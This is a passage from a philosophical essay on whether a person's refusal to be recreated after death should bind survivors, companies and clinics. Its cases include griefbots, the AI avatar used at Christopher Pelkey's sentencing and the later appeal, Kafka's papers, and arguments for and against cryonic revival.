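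The dispute seems to depend on whether something bad has happened to Bob. Partridge and Taylor would say it hasn't, and no further argument about time or causes will change their minds. Most people probably side with Boonin here, and if they do, they should also accept that a griefbot can harm the person it imitates, though this doesn't tell them how much. Boonin suggests weighing such harms by the strength of the desire, and he compares taking organs from a dead person who had refused with taking an organ from a living person who had refused and will never notice. The equivalent for griefbots would be secretly building a chatbot of a living person who had asked people not to. That would be unpleasant, but much less serious than taking someone's kidney.

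### What refusals do for people who are still alive

Luper (2004) warned in *Posthumous harm* that if events after a person's death cannot harm that person, others may seem free to disregard any instructions he or she left. The best reply draws on Partridge's remarks about Nobel. Someone who dreads becoming a chatbot feels that dread while she is alive. It eases if she sees that people generally respect such wishes, and it grows each time she hears that someone ignored one.

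The reassurance has practical effects too. In *A Right to Be Left Dead*, the law professor Mark Bartholomew (2024) suggests that people may stop sharing their words online if they have no say in how others, even family, reuse them. A mother who expected her messages to be turned into a griefbot might write fewer or duller ones. None of this requires a theory of when the dead suffer harm, so even a convinced Epicurean can accept it.

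But this argument supports the general practice of honouring refusals better than it supports honouring any particular one. Suppose a widower builds a griefbot of his wife, who had begged him not to, on a computer that never connects to the internet. He tells nobody, talks to it for a month and deletes it. No living person is any less secure as a result, except perhaps the widower, who now knows how easily his own last wishes might be ignored. Partridge would answer that people should ask which rules they want to live under, and that a rule permitting secret breaches reassures no one. That is a good reason to have a strict rule, but a weaker reason for the widower to obey it when he knows that nobody will find out.

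The answer is much stronger when applied to a company, or to an AI system that millions of people use. If a chatbot would imitate a dead person who had refused reconstruction for anyone who asked in private, each conversation might stay secret, but it would soon be common knowledge that the chatbot did this.

The reassurance also weakens over time. An article for the Prindle Institute discusses why museum visitors who would be upset to see a friend's corpse on display are untroubled by Egyptian mummies, whose wishes nobody consulted. It suggests that people can easily picture a dead friend alive and hurt, but can't do so for someone who died thousands of years ago. If so, a refusal will matter less and less to the living as those who knew the person die. Someone who fears reconstruction in the year 2300 can take comfort only if people honour very old refusals, and at present they have little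 reason to.

A large benefit to the living can also outweigh the reassurance. Chan gives the example of the overcrowded cemeteries of eighteenth-century Paris, which were encroaching on the property of the living. The city moved the bones to underground tunnels, now the Catacombs, where tourists view them. The dead would plausibly have objected, but Parisians needed the land.

### Kafka's papers

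Franz Kafka, who died in June 1924, left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his diaries, letters and unpublished manuscripts unread. Brod published *The Trial* within a year and *The Castle* in 1926. Kafka, whom few people had read in his lifetime, became one of the most admired writers of the century.

If only the living have claims, Brod did the right thing, because burning Kafka's manuscripts would have deprived millions of readers for nobody's sake. Someone who agrees with Boonin can also approve, reasoning that the readers' gain outweighed the harm to Kafka, but would add that Brod had something to regret.

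Brod offered a different defence. He had told Kafka beforehand that he would refuse, and he argued that Kafka would have chosen another executor if he had been serious. This argument has some force, but Kafka had also asked his last companion, Dora Diamant, to burn some of his work while he was alive, and she did.

Writers since then have known that a friend may do what Brod did, so the safe course is to burn the pages oneself. Bartholomew gives the example of President James Garfield, whom an assassin shot in July 1881. Garfield lived for another 79 days and in that time destroyed a large part of his papers, as the law allowed. Few people could do the same today, because copies of what they wrote sit on servers and on other people's phones. They depend on the restraint of others far more than Garfield did, so a reliable custom of restraint matters more to them.

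Most reconstructions also lack the benefit that excused Brod, who gave readers books that Kafka himself had written. A griefbot of an ordinary person comforts a few survivors at most, and a program that wrote new stories in Kafka's style could please his readers without pretending to be him.

### If the person exists again

Everything so far has assumed that the person is gone for good. Heathwood sets the afterlife aside because, if people go on existing, later events can harm them in the ordinary way. The same would be true if a clinic revived a woman from cryonic storage. She may not exist when the staff decide to wake her, but their decision can still harm her later, just as the company's dumping could harm a child who did not yet exist. If she wakes in pain, or among strangers in a world she can't bear, she exists when she suffers, so the existence requirement is met.

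The Epicurean argument can be used to defend making a griefbot, but not truly reviving a person, because a revived person would be alive and have claims. Whether it can defend emulation depends on whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person. An emulation that felt nothing would be in the same position as a griefbot. If it were conscious and the same person who had refused, she would have a claim against its maker. If it were conscious but someone new, the person who refused still could not be harmed, but the new person would have claims of their own.

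Even for true revival, Dworkin would give the woman's old instruction an authority of its own, while this view treats it only as evidence about how she would feel on waking. It is perhaps poor evidence, since she wrote it without knowing what she would wake to. She would have a complaint only if she were miserable, and it would be a living person's complaint about her misery.

It is unclear how revival could have made her worse off, because that seems to compare her present life with a time when she had no level of well-being, not even zero. Still, most people would agree that a life of unrelieved torment is worse than no life at all. A cautious Epicurean would therefore want to know what kind of life awaited her, and whether she could end it, before giving much weight to what she had signed.

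### A right that lasts twenty years

Bartholomew has worked out what a legal version of this view might look like. He believes the dead deserve respect and have some rights, but he wants a right against digital reanimation to be narrow, "yielding to the critical interests of the living when necessary".

Bartholomew starts from how American law treats different interests after death. Claims about dignity and privacy mostly end with the person, on the reasoning that the dead can't feel embarrassed. Protection against misleading advertising continues because the customers being misled are alive. Property passes to heirs, within limits. Bartholomew thinks existing law can already deal with someone who torments a grieving family with an avatar or fakes a dead star's endorsement. He sees a gap in entertainment, where a studio can use an actor's old performances to generate new ones. He would therefore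 treat the right to control such uses as property, as most recent state laws on publicity do.

The right would last twenty years after death, which he takes to be one generation. Drawing on the critic W. David Marx, he argues mainly that art renews itself when the young react against their elders, and that AI copies of dead stars tend to give audiences more of what they already like. If heirs controlled those copies for many decades, they would keep the same performers in circulation and block irreverent uses.

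He also thinks having no right at all would be worse. Companies would rush to exploit a star within hours of a fatal overdose, and studios could lose control of unfinished work such as *Furious 7*, which its makers completed digitally after Paul Walker died during production. A short term would also give heirs a reason to gather recordings before they decay, so that historians and teachers could later consult a good likeness. For someone who never wanted a likeness made, this last advantage is almost a disadvantage.

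Under Bartholomew's proposal, only people who used their identity commercially while alive would have the right. Everyone else's persona would be free for anyone to use from the day they died, subject to other laws. He wants to leave room for AI research, which he compares with the use of dead bodies in medicine, and to prevent mass lawsuits over data that firms have collected from public websites. He acknowledges that this conflicts with the wishes of people who wanted no commercial use of themselves in life or death, but thinks those wishes should give way.

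Bartholomew is more generous to people who want to give the right up. Someone might want artists to work freely, or heirs to earn their own living, but there is currently no established way to arrange this. He would let people abandon the right and have a public register record that they had. He also suggests a small annual fee for keeping the right, which heirs who knew of such a wish could stop paying. His register would list people who had allowed reconstruction, the reverse of the register of refusals that the lawyer in National Magazine proposed.

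The obvious objection is that a twenty-year term cannot fulfil a wish never to be reconstructed. A singer who died in 2030 would lose her protection in 2050, just when the technology might be good enough to produce the reconstruction she had feared. Under Bartholomew's term, Robin Williams's right would lapse in 2034, five years before the restriction Williams himself set. The right would not protect private people who refused reconstruction.

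Bartholomew could answer that a dead person's dignity matters less as time passes, and that the family's shock has faded after twenty years. But the singer is alive when she says "never", and a promise that expires will not reassure her. He takes that kind of worry seriously when he warns that people may stop sharing their words, though he doesn't apply it to the length of the term.

His proposal on data would do more for her. He would require online platforms to offer users a clear option to have their whole account deleted at death, so that neither the company nor the family could use its contents. He compares this with letting authors burn their manuscripts. Deletion would not expire after twenty years, and it would be open to people who had never sold anything with their face on it. But it would not remove the messages on her friends' phones.

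## The view that survivors share the decision

Some writers on griefbots conclude that a person's refusal to be reconstructed, however clear, is one claim among several, because other people have a share in the material it covers. For example, a dead woman's messages to her friends are partly theirs, since they wrote half of each conversation and kept it for their own reasons.

The best argument for this view is that survivors' memories of a dead person belong to the survivors. In 1907 the English critic Edmund Gosse published *Father and Son*, about his upbringing by a strict Puritan naturalist who had died in 1888 and would surely have hated the book. Gosse didn't need his father's permission, because the childhood he described was his own. In the same way, a widow's knowledge of how her husband told a joke is hers. He could ask her not to repeat his jokes, but if his request bound her,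 so would requests from everyone else she had known, and she would have hardly any of her own life left to describe. On this argument, a person can refuse reconstruction only on his own behalf, not on behalf of everyone who knew him.

The same reasoning limits what a person's consent can cover. A man who gives a griefbot company his whole inbox also gives it what his sister told him in confidence, without her agreement. Anyone who accepts shared ownership has to let her object to a griefbot he wanted, as well as let his widow ask for one he didn't want.

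### Continuing bonds, and what griefbots do to mourners

The survivors' claim is stronger if a refusal would deny them something they need. Freud's early account of grief suggests that it wouldn't. He described successful mourning as withdrawing one's feelings from the dead person and investing them in someone new. (He doesn't seem to have managed it himself. Nine years after his daughter Sophie died, he wrote to a bereaved friend that nothing would ever fill the gap, and that this was how it should be.)

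In a 1996 book, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman set out the theory of continuing bonds, which holds that many healthy mourners keep up a relationship with the dead person and change it over time. For example, they talk at the grave or ask themselves what their mother would have advised. Silverman and Nickman had earlier worked on a study of 125 children who had lost a parent. Four months after the death, more than half of the children still talked to that parent.

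*From Personator Sacrifice to Digital Sacrifice* (Wang, 2026) describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether this theory supports griefbots. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler think a chatbot can be a medium for such a bond. Cristina Voinea thinks mourners may find it harder to begin a new life if they keep getting replies that make the dead person seem near, even though they know the person is dead.

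Psychologists have found that different kinds of bond with the dead are associated with different experiences of grief. In 2010 Nigel Field and Charles Filanosky surveyed 502 people who had lost someone between eighteen months and four years earlier. Those who used the dead person as an inner guide tended to report more personal growth. Illusions of seeing or hearing the dead were more common after violent deaths and among people who felt responsible for the death. A survey like this can't show what caused what. A griefbot also doesn't fit clearly into either kind, since its voice comes from outside the user, unlike an inner guide, but the user knows its source, unlike that of an illusion.

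The evidence on griefbots comes mostly from small studies. Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, some as a simulation of the dead person and some only as a listener, and found that the chatbots could help people cope. Li and Lan interviewed only people who had kept using a simulation, so their results exclude anyone who quit early because it upset them. Manning and colleagues recorded people's first reactions but did not follow their grief over time. None of these studies compared griefbot users with similar mourners who didn't use one, so they can't show whether griefbots shorten grief, prolong it or make no difference.

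These studies are weak support for overriding a refusal. A family that honours a refusal can still talk at the grave, keep the voicemails and tell the stories. Anyone who wants to override it for the sake of the bereaved would have to show that a program that answers gives them a large benefit that these older habits don't. That may be true for some people, but the studies don't establish it.

### Relational authority

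Unlike a bond with a dead parent, which involves two people, a griefbot usually also involves a company that decides what the program can say and how anyone can end it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) build their account of shared decisions around this difference in *Beloved Afterlives*. They use "relational authority" to mean that permission to make a dead person speak is spread across people, records, providers and audiences, and that its scope changes as the imitation becomes more inventive, lasts longer or reaches more people.

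Suppose a mother records stories for a program that plays them back to her son. After her death he inherits the account. The company then replaces the playback software with a language model, which answers questions she never answered. Later, a cousin posts a clip online. The mother agreed to the recordings, but it is doubtful that she agreed to what came later. Other people now have reason to complain too, such as a sister who appears in the stories.

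Shi and DiFranzo would give "affected-party standing" to anyone whose data, photographs or family role is involved in an imitation of a dead person. Anyone with standing could ask for a review, and the provider would have to preserve the disputed material, identify whose authority the imitation rests on, and explain its decision. Standing would not give everyone "an equal veto", so the dead person's wishes could count for more than a cousin's.

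Shi and DiFranzo focus on how a permission can fail to cover later uses. Their reasoning suggests that a refusal is more likely to apply to them. The mother's consent to a playback program doesn't cover a fluent imitation because the imitation does more than she agreed to. If she had refused even the playback program, she would almost certainly have refused the imitation too. The exception is someone who objected only to bad imitations and might have accepted a good one.

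### What a refusal would have changed in four cases

The journalist James Vlahos built his "Dadbot" after his father, John, received a terminal diagnosis. Vlahos recorded about a dozen hour-long interviews with John, had them transcribed into roughly 200 pages, and wrote a program that matched a user's questions to stories, jokes, songs and audio clips. The program tended to respond awkwardly when the recordings held no answer. Shi and DiFranzo consider this a strength, because a user could tell when the program had no words of John's to draw on. John could have prevented this Dadbot without any law or register by declining the interviews.

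Michael Bommer consented to a reconstruction of himself when he was dying of cancer. Working with the company Eternos, he recorded 300 phrases so that it could clone his voice, and answered questions about his life so that language models could compose new replies from his answers. A German newspaper reported that the program would belong to his wife and that she could delete it, but she was unsure whether she would ever use it. His consent could not oblige her to talk to it. The sharing view easily explains this, since the relationship belonged to both of them and he could not consent on her behalf.

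Jessica Pereira took no part in the simulation that her fiancé, Joshua Barbeau, made of her with Project December. He gave the service a short description of her and some of her old texts and Facebook messages, and a language model produced new sentences in her style. If she had left a refusal, honouring it would have depended on his conscience, because he already had everything he needed to make the simulation. He could have replied that many of the messages were written to him and that the grief was his. Shi and DiFranzo accept that a partner may be the best judge of whether a line sounds right. They seem right that this doesn't settle whether he may create new lines for her.

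In the last case, strangers recreated Qiao Renliang, a Chinese singer and actor who died in 2016. In March 2024, a synthetic video of him greeting his fans spread on short-video platforms. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. Other people were selling courses on making such videos. A refusal from Qiao would have strengthened his father's complaint, though it would probably not have stopped anyone from making the video. The view that survivors share the decision has an advantage here over the view that a refusal is binding, because it gives the father grounds to object even if his son never expressed a wish.

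Barbeau's case is the only one in which a refusal would have directly opposed what a survivor wanted. Supporters of the view that survivors share the decision therefore have to defend it mainly for private griefbots made by people who loved the dead person, which are also the hardest to police.

### Reconstruction as a mourning rite

Wang, a philosopher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, begins with what descendants owe the dead. Confucian ethics asks them to grieve when they mourn and to show reverence when they sacrifice. They should grieve fully and then moderate their grief, and the rites help them do both. A griefbot on the phone can interfere with this. Every message reminds someone who grieves too much of their loss, while someone who grieves too little may stop feeling that anyone has gone. Daily use also produces closeness without respect. Wang argues that someone who would take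 comfort from anything that played his father's part doesn't really love his father.

Wang's remedy revives the personator (*shi*), a living person who in ancient China sat in for the dead at sacrifices and accepted the food and drink. Wooden tablets replaced personators in the Warring States period, and portraits spread from the Tang and Song dynasties. The Song philosopher Cheng Yi objected that if a painter got a single hair wrong, the family would be sacrificing to somebody else. Wang proposes the griefbot as the next step. It would stand in a physical or online ancestral hall, and the family would turn to it at set times, since the *Book of Rites* warns that sacrificing too often breeds disrespect and sacrificing too rarely breeds forgetting.

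Other scholars would limit griefbots to treating prolonged grief, or to a short period after the death. Wang replies that switching the griefbot off would put the family through a second death. But he also suggests an optional module that lets users choose how often they talk to it, which seems to allow the daily use that his own limit rules out.

A father's refusal to become a griefbot would pose a problem for this proposal, because the rites are his descendants' duty and he may have no power to release them from it. But Wang also relies on the principle that spirits attach to no single kind of object, which he uses to extend the old defence of portraits to machines. If a spirit can rest in a tablet or a painting, the family can use one of those to do everything it owes him. So even on Wang's premises, there is little reason to build the griefbot he refused.

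### Christopher Pelkey in court

Stacey Wales had collected 48 statements from other people for the sentencing of the man who killed her brother, but she could not write her own. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, reports that Wales had not forgiven the gunman, Gabriel Horcasitas, but could hear her brother's voice in her head forgiving him. So she wrote a script for her brother to deliver in a video. Her husband and a business partner made the video in a few days from a funeral photograph and about four and a half minutes of footage. They digitally removed the sunglasses from his hat and trimmed his beard, which had confused the software.

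The avatar began by saying it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. It told Horcasitas that in another life they could probably have been friends, and said: "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Judge Todd Lang said he loved it. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), he called it genuine, spoke of Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness", and remarked that he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then sentenced Horcasitas to the maximum, ten and a half years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

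Accounts differ on whether the avatar forgave anyone. Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, and the Canadian lawyer in National Magazine both write that it did, and the family's own lawyer called it a message of forgiveness. Wales later said, in O'Grady, that she had left forgiveness out because she was unsure of it. The script fits her account, since the lines addressed to Horcasitas express a belief in forgiveness but never say "I forgive you." But her explanation is hard to reconcile with what she told Kim in 2025, that it was very clear to her what her brother would say.

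On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction and threw out the sentence. The state had defended the video as reliable because Wales was close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. Relatives also defended it, arguing that it was clearly credited to her, as Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) notes. The three judges answered that it showed "the imaginings of the victim's sister" as if they were the victim's own thoughts. In an earlier Arizona case, photographs of a murdered policeman's children at his grave had come close to the limit, but those recorded something that had happened. The court did not object to the genuine footage in the same video as the AI recreation, as Brown (2026) points out in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*.

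The ruling protects defendants and does not restrict a family that shows an avatar at a funeral. Nobody had asked the court whether the family wronged Pelkey, who left no reported wish about being recreated in this way. However, the judges did identify a problem with a survivor speaking as the dead person. They wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim himself thought, and that no disclaimer could repair this.

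### Owning a memory without owning the voice

The main objection to the sharing view is that survivors may own their memories, and half of the messages, without having a right to produce new speech in the dead person's name. An English court made a similar distinction in 1741, when Alexander Pope sued the bookseller Edmund Curll for printing his letters. It held that the recipient of a letter owns the paper, but the writer keeps the right to publish the words. A griefbot goes further than Curll did, because it produces messages the dead person never wrote.

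Defenders of sharing can point out that people have always invented speech for the dead. Gosse gave his father whole speeches, and later biographers have doubted many of the details. But he wrote as the son, so a reader who found the father too harsh could suspect the son of being unfair. Wales could now do the same. She told Gault that at the new hearing she is ready to read out herself the script she wrote for her brother. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." If the court allows it, the judge will hear the same words from a woman who wanted the maximum sentence and has said the video was meant to sway him, and he can weigh them accordingly. The family also had a statement that Pelkey himself had once written, which his brother read aloud in court.

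The objection is weaker in private, where there is no judge to mislead and a widow who types to an imitation of her husband knows who set it up. It still applies, though. Li and Lan's interviewee with the scarf also knew she was talking to a program, and knowing this did not protect her own memory.

The argument from shared memory seems to justify less than its defenders want. It entitles survivors to keep and quote a dead person's messages, and to write an unflattering book about that person. If the person clearly refused to be reconstructed, it doesn't entitle survivors to an avatar that addresses other people, and it gives only modest support to one that only they talk to.

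### When survivors disagree

Sharing a decision is harder when the people who share it want different things. Shi and DiFranzo discuss this problem in the case of pets, which can neither consent nor refuse. One owner of a dog uploads photographs and sets up a chatbot that sends messages in the dog's voice. The other owner likes the photographs but can't stand the messages. The first owner has control because he holds the account, but that doesn't mean his choice is right. Shi and DiFranzo would let the second owner ask the company to separate the shared pictures from the invented speech, so that it could remove the speech and keep the pictures. Only 11 of the 93 services they audited publicly described a clear process for objections.

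Photographs can be separated, and a company could take a brother's letters out of the training material, but a mother's voice can't be divided between a child who wants to hear it and one who can't bear to. Letting any one sibling veto its use would favour whoever is most easily upset, and a majority vote would be a strange way to decide whether to recreate a mother's voice. Perhaps the best available rule is that a private griefbot needs only the agreement of the people who use it and of those whose words went into it, while one that appears at a wedding or on social media needs the agreement of the close family, who can't easily avoid it.

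Families often won't have that discussion in time. Wales told KYMA that her family first saw the avatar when she unveiled it in the courtroom (*Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case*, 2026). She has said it helped them, and relatives defended it on appeal. But if a brother had hated it, he would not have known until it was shown in front of the judge.

A refusal is most useful to survivors in disputes like these. It gives them an answer that none of them chose, so the reluctant sibling doesn't have to be the one who denies the others a griefbot of their mother. The lawyer in National Magazine would extend this to people who left no instructions. The next of kin would decide, but they would have to follow what the person would have wanted, not what they themselves long to hear. That is a good rule for an honest family, but an outsider could hardly check whether anyone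 had followed it, since the relatives who want the griefbot are also the witnesses to what the dead person was like.

### Children

A young child may be among the survivors, with as much at stake as anyone but no way to take part in the decision. The researchers who invented MaNana and Stay also imagined a dying mother who commissions a bot to help her eight-year-old son cope with her death. In National Magazine's retelling, the bot comforts him at first, but when he speaks of his mother in the past tense, it corrects him and says that she will always be there and that they will see each other again.

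The lawyer adds that children come to understand that death is permanent between about five and seven. The boy in the story is past that age, so his trouble is that a voice he trusts is contradicting what he already understands. The worry is more basic for the widow's two small children, who say goodnight to a simulation of their father, because they may be learning what death is from something that behaves as if he hadn't died. Silverman and Nickman's work showed that many bereaved children talk to a dead parent, and this seems to do them no harm. But the parent doesn't normally reply, and the silence may be part of how children learn that death is permanent. This is a guess, and testing it would take years of following such children.

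If survivors share the decision, someone has to exercise a child's share, normally the surviving parent. In the widow's case, that parent is also the person who most wants the griefbot. If her husband had left a refusal, it would have mattered because he was the children's father, apart from any concern about privacy or posthumous harm. "Don't let them grow up with a machine that pretends to be me" is partly a decision about how to raise them. Such instructions don't bind the surviving parent, who has to raise the children at ages the other parent never saw, but a decent parent would find them hard to ignore.

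## The view that bringing someone back can be a rescue

If doctors could wake a man from cryonic storage, in good health and with his memories, they would be saving his life. Making a griefbot of him would not save him, because it is only a program that talks like him. People who see revival as a rescue compare a refusal to be revived to the cards some patients carry to tell doctors which treatments they reject. Doctors take these cards very seriously but do not obey every one.

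Someone who refused revival might still end up in storage. Relatives may have arranged it despite the refusal, or the person may have signed up, changed their mind and told only a friend.

### Treating first and asking later

Doctors treat an unconscious patient when nobody knows what she would want, because most people want to live and a patient saved against her wishes can at least object later. A clear refusal changes this. In 1979 Georgette Malette, a Jehovah's Witness, was severely injured in a car crash in Ontario. A nurse found a card in her purse on which she refused blood under any circumstances. The card had no date, and the doctor could not tell whether it still expressed her wishes, so he gave her a transfusion, which may well have saved her life. She sued him, and in 1990 an appeals court upheld her award of $20,000.

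A Michigan court reached the opposite decision a year later. Cindy Werth, also a Jehovah's Witness, had signed a form refusing transfusions before she gave birth to twins, and a doctor gave her blood when she bled heavily afterwards. The judges sided with the doctor, partly because Werth had not thought she might die when she signed the form. Similarly, in English law, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an advance refusal does not apply if there are good grounds to think that the signer did not foresee the current circumstances and that foreseeing them would have affected the decision.

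Nearly every refusal of revival is open to doubts like these, because nobody who signs one today has met a revived person or knows what a revived person's life would be like.

The comparison with hospitals works only if a stored body is a patient rather than a corpse. Cryonics Archive's *Matters of Life and Death* points out that if every unconscious person with an uncertain prognosis counted as dead, intensive care units would be full of dead people. Shaw (2009), in *Cryoethics*, uses a definition under which people die only when the brain structures that hold their memory and personality are beyond recovery even in principle. Similarly, a computer with a smashed processor but an intact disk would still have its memory and could be repaired. If cryonics works, Shaw concludes, its users were never really dead, and reviving them is like restarting a heart. The legal scholar Nils Hoppe (2016),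 in *Justice Cryogenically Delayed is Justice Denied?*, observes that if revival became possible, cryonics companies would suddenly have hundreds of comatose patients in their care, with all the duties that brings.

Emergency doctors have to guess what a patient would want because waiting could kill the patient. But a stored body hardly changes in a century, so a clinic could spend years looking for a letter or a friend who remembers the person's wishes. The emergency comes in the hours after death, when someone must decide whether to preserve the brain at all. Treating first at that stage would mean storing people whose wishes are in doubt and deciding later whether to wake them.

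The strength of the case for doing even that depends on whether revival is plausible. The Cryonics Society reports surveys in which neuroscientists gave a median probability of 40 per cent that memories could persist in a well-preserved brain, and doctors gave a median of 25 per cent that revival would eventually happen. These are guesses about technology that does not exist, but few people would ignore a one-in-four chance of saving a life.

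### The argument from reversibility

Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher whose 1964 book launched cryonics, told doubters that they had nothing to lose. If they disliked the future, they could "destroy themselves, or else climb back into the freezer" (quoted in Story 2024, *Cryonics*). Ettinger was trying to persuade people to sign up, but the same reasoning can support waking someone who refused. If she objects to being woken, she can choose death again, but she can't choose anything while she is dead.

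A little arithmetic shows how powerful this is. Let *p* be the probability that she would want to go on living once awake, *L* the value to her of the life she would then have, and *c* the cost to her of an unwanted awakening that she can end whenever she likes. If only her welfare counts, the clinic should wake her when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose she would have fifty good years, and that an unwanted awakening is as bad for her as a good week is good. Then the rule favours reviving her if *p*, the chance that she would be glad, is more than about one in 2,600. No refusal, however firm, could make a clinic that sure she would be sorry. The rule would therefore override practically every refusal ever written, which is a reason to examine closely what it leaves out.

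Thau (2020), in *Cryonics for all?*, asks whether governments should pay for cryonics, encourage it or even require it, and argues that respect for autonomy counts in favour of such policies. This makes some sense if autonomy means having choices still to make, because a person in storage, unlike one who has been buried, may one day be able to choose again. Someone like Dworkin, who thinks autonomy means shaping one's life by one's own values, would reply that this includes deciding when one's life ends.

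### Fedorov and the duty to resurrect everyone

Nikolai Fedorov, a librarian in nineteenth-century Moscow, went further than any cryonicist by calling for the bodily resurrection of everyone who had ever lived. He thought the living owe their lives to their dead parents and ancestors, and that it is shameful to enjoy what the dead built while leaving them in the ground. He urged humanity to give up war and put its science into this "common task". Each generation would restore its parents, who would then restore theirs. Scientists would find and reassemble the scattered particles of the dead, and people would settle other planets to make room for them. Fedorov was a devout Orthodox Christian and believed God meant to raise the dead through human work.

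Refusals are hard to fit into this scheme. In Fedorov's view, children owe their parents resurrection whether or not the parents asked for it, so it isn't clear that the parents could release them from this duty. He regarded death as an evil that blind nature inflicts on people, and would presumably have treated a wish to stay dead as a mistake for the living to correct.

In *You Only Live Twice*, the Russian life-extension advocate Alexey Turchin updates the idea by proposing that a future AI simulate all of human history, using DNA and surviving records to keep it close to what happened. The AI would save each mind at the moment of its simulated death and move it to an afterlife resembling the one the person had expected. Turchin cites Fedorov's duty and adds his own argument that if someone resurrects one woman, she will be lonely and will owe the same duty to her own parents, so everybody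 has to come back.

Turchin does discuss people who refuse, but he gives two different answers. At one point he suggests that the AI not run a model of any mind that would prefer not to return. Later he suggests replacing people who object to simulation with "NPCs", like the background characters in a video game, wherever they appear in other people's lives. This would spare the person who refused from living again, but the others would still get an imitation of her.

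His remaining proposals are less respectful. He thinks most of the problems that make people want to die could be solved in the future. In extreme cases, the AI could split a person into two personalities, keep the one made of the parts that want to live, and switch off the other. The woman who refused would then have a successor made from the parts of her that disagreed with her decision.

Turchin also argues that if there are many universes, some contain hostile AIs that will resurrect people regardless of their wishes. A woman who refuses revival because she fears such AIs only reduces the number of her copies that friendly AIs revive. He concludes that a friendly AI should probably work out what she would have wanted had she known this, rather than take her refusal literally. Even if he is right about the universes, his argument gives no reason to revive someone who refused because she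 thought one life was enough.

*Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov's survey of possible methods, lists the conditions under which resurrection could happen. One is that our descendants will want it and will therefore settle the ethical and legal questions in its favour. This predicts what people will do but doesn't show that they would be right. Turchin and Chernyakov do allow that a person could set conditions for their own resurrection.

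### What defenders of cryonics say about people who refuse

Philosophical defences of cryonics are mostly about people choosing it for themselves. Moen (2015), in *The case for cryonics*, argues that burial and cremation make death certain, so even a small chance of revival can make cryonics a rational choice. Someone who accepts this may think refusing is also rational, and it doesn't follow that anyone else may choose for her.

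Shaw adapts Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of infinite reward justifies believing in God, to cryonics, whose possible benefits he thinks are "virtually infinite". He still gives weight to consent. He counts stored people's obvious wish for revival in their favour, and says there would be no evidence of consent from people who chose burial, even if their bodies had lasted well.

Other advocates rely on consent. *Ethics of Non-ideal Cryonics Cases* (Wowk, 2006) describes the ideal case as a terminally ill patient who agrees to suspension. *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (Cerullo, 2016) calls brain preservation a life-saving procedure and defends it by appealing to individual autonomy, which would equally protect a person who didn't want it. Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg defend "cryothanasia", in which doctors help a patient die so that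 preservation can begin early enough. According to BioEdge's *A cool idea for an afterlife*, they argue that this ends suffering, as euthanasia does, without ending life permanently. Their argument concerns patients who choose to die in the hope of being revived, and it does not show that anyone may preserve a patient who wants only to die.

Some advocates would make cryonics the default. The philosopher David Pearce, writing in Immortalists Magazine, mentions opt-out cryonics and says it would need legal and ethical safeguards. An opt-out rule would cover people who had said nothing but exempt those who had refused. So among these writers, only Thau, who considers compulsory cryonics, comes close to saying that a government could overrule people who object.

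### Patients may refuse to be rescued

Anyone who compares revival with medicine has to accept medicine's rules about consent. In 2016, a British court let a dying 14-year-old girl arrange her own cryopreservation. Biostasis' *Who Decides What We Can Do With Our Body (and Brain)?*, a statement advocates issued after the ruling, supported her choice by quoting an American ethics manual for doctors, which says that patients may give "informed consent or refusal". That right to refuse also protects someone who would rather be buried.

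A patient's happiness afterwards does not settle whether it was right to override their refusal. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas blinded Dax Cowart and burned most of his body. He begged his doctors to stop treating him, but they carried on for months. He later became a lawyer, married and said that he enjoyed his life. Until his death in 2019, he still maintained that the doctors had been wrong to force treatment on him, and that his later happiness did not change this. Whether people who reject rescue are usually glad of it later is a separate question.

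A revived person's gladness would be weaker evidence than Cowart's. Turchin and Chernyakov point out that resurrection is paradoxical because the reviver works hard to recreate the same person, then must immediately start changing her so that she can cope with the new world. A clinic that could repair a damaged brain could probably also make the patient content. If the staff had adjusted her mood or values, her gratitude would be little evidence of whether she had been right to refuse.

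Waking someone also does more harm than the argument from reversibility assumes. A woman who wanted her life to end at eighty, with her family around her, can't get that ending back by dying a second time among strangers. Letting her die again would only limit the harm, because she had refused to be woken at all. She might also find it hard to say no to descendants who had waited a century to meet her. And someone who refused because he believes only God should raise the dead may well believe that suicide is a sin, and so be unable to choose to die again.

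The rescue argument gives much stronger grounds for interpreting a refusal than for overriding it. Suppose a man with incurable cancer wrote "Don't bring me back" because he pictured waking up with the same pain, and doctors can now cure him. They could fairly conclude from his reason that the refusal doesn't cover a painless revival. They could not conclude this about someone who wrote that she wanted no more life, even a good one.

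### Waking with no way out

Ettinger assumed that an unhappy person could leave. Story calls a situation a trap if a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and she can't end it. Only a few authors, including Minerva, had noticed that cryonics might lead to such a trap. Story's worst example is a virtual world in which uploaded minds run at 10,000 times normal speed. A woman finds it unbearably tedious, but the company that owns it makes money from its residents and won't let them die. The company stays in business for fifty years, which she experiences as 500,000 years.

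Well-meaning people could also trap someone in a life they can't end. Story suggests that a future society might forbid suicide for reasons that suit nearly everyone except a person revived from the past. In an earlier article, also called *Cryonics* (2022), Story imagines a woman who has severe dementia because the preservation damaged her brain. Advanced medicine keeps her alive for centuries, but she can't enjoy her life or decide to end it.

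These cases change the arithmetic. If *q* is the probability of a trap and *T* is how bad it would be, waking her is the better bet only when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *c* + *q* × *T*

If a year of Story's tedium is as bad as a good year is good, a one-in-10,000 chance of being trapped for 500,000 years cancels out fifty good years, even if she would otherwise be certain to enjoy them. A defender of cryonics can answer with Shaw's virtually infinite benefits. Once both sides use numbers this large, the result depends almost entirely on probabilities that nobody knows.

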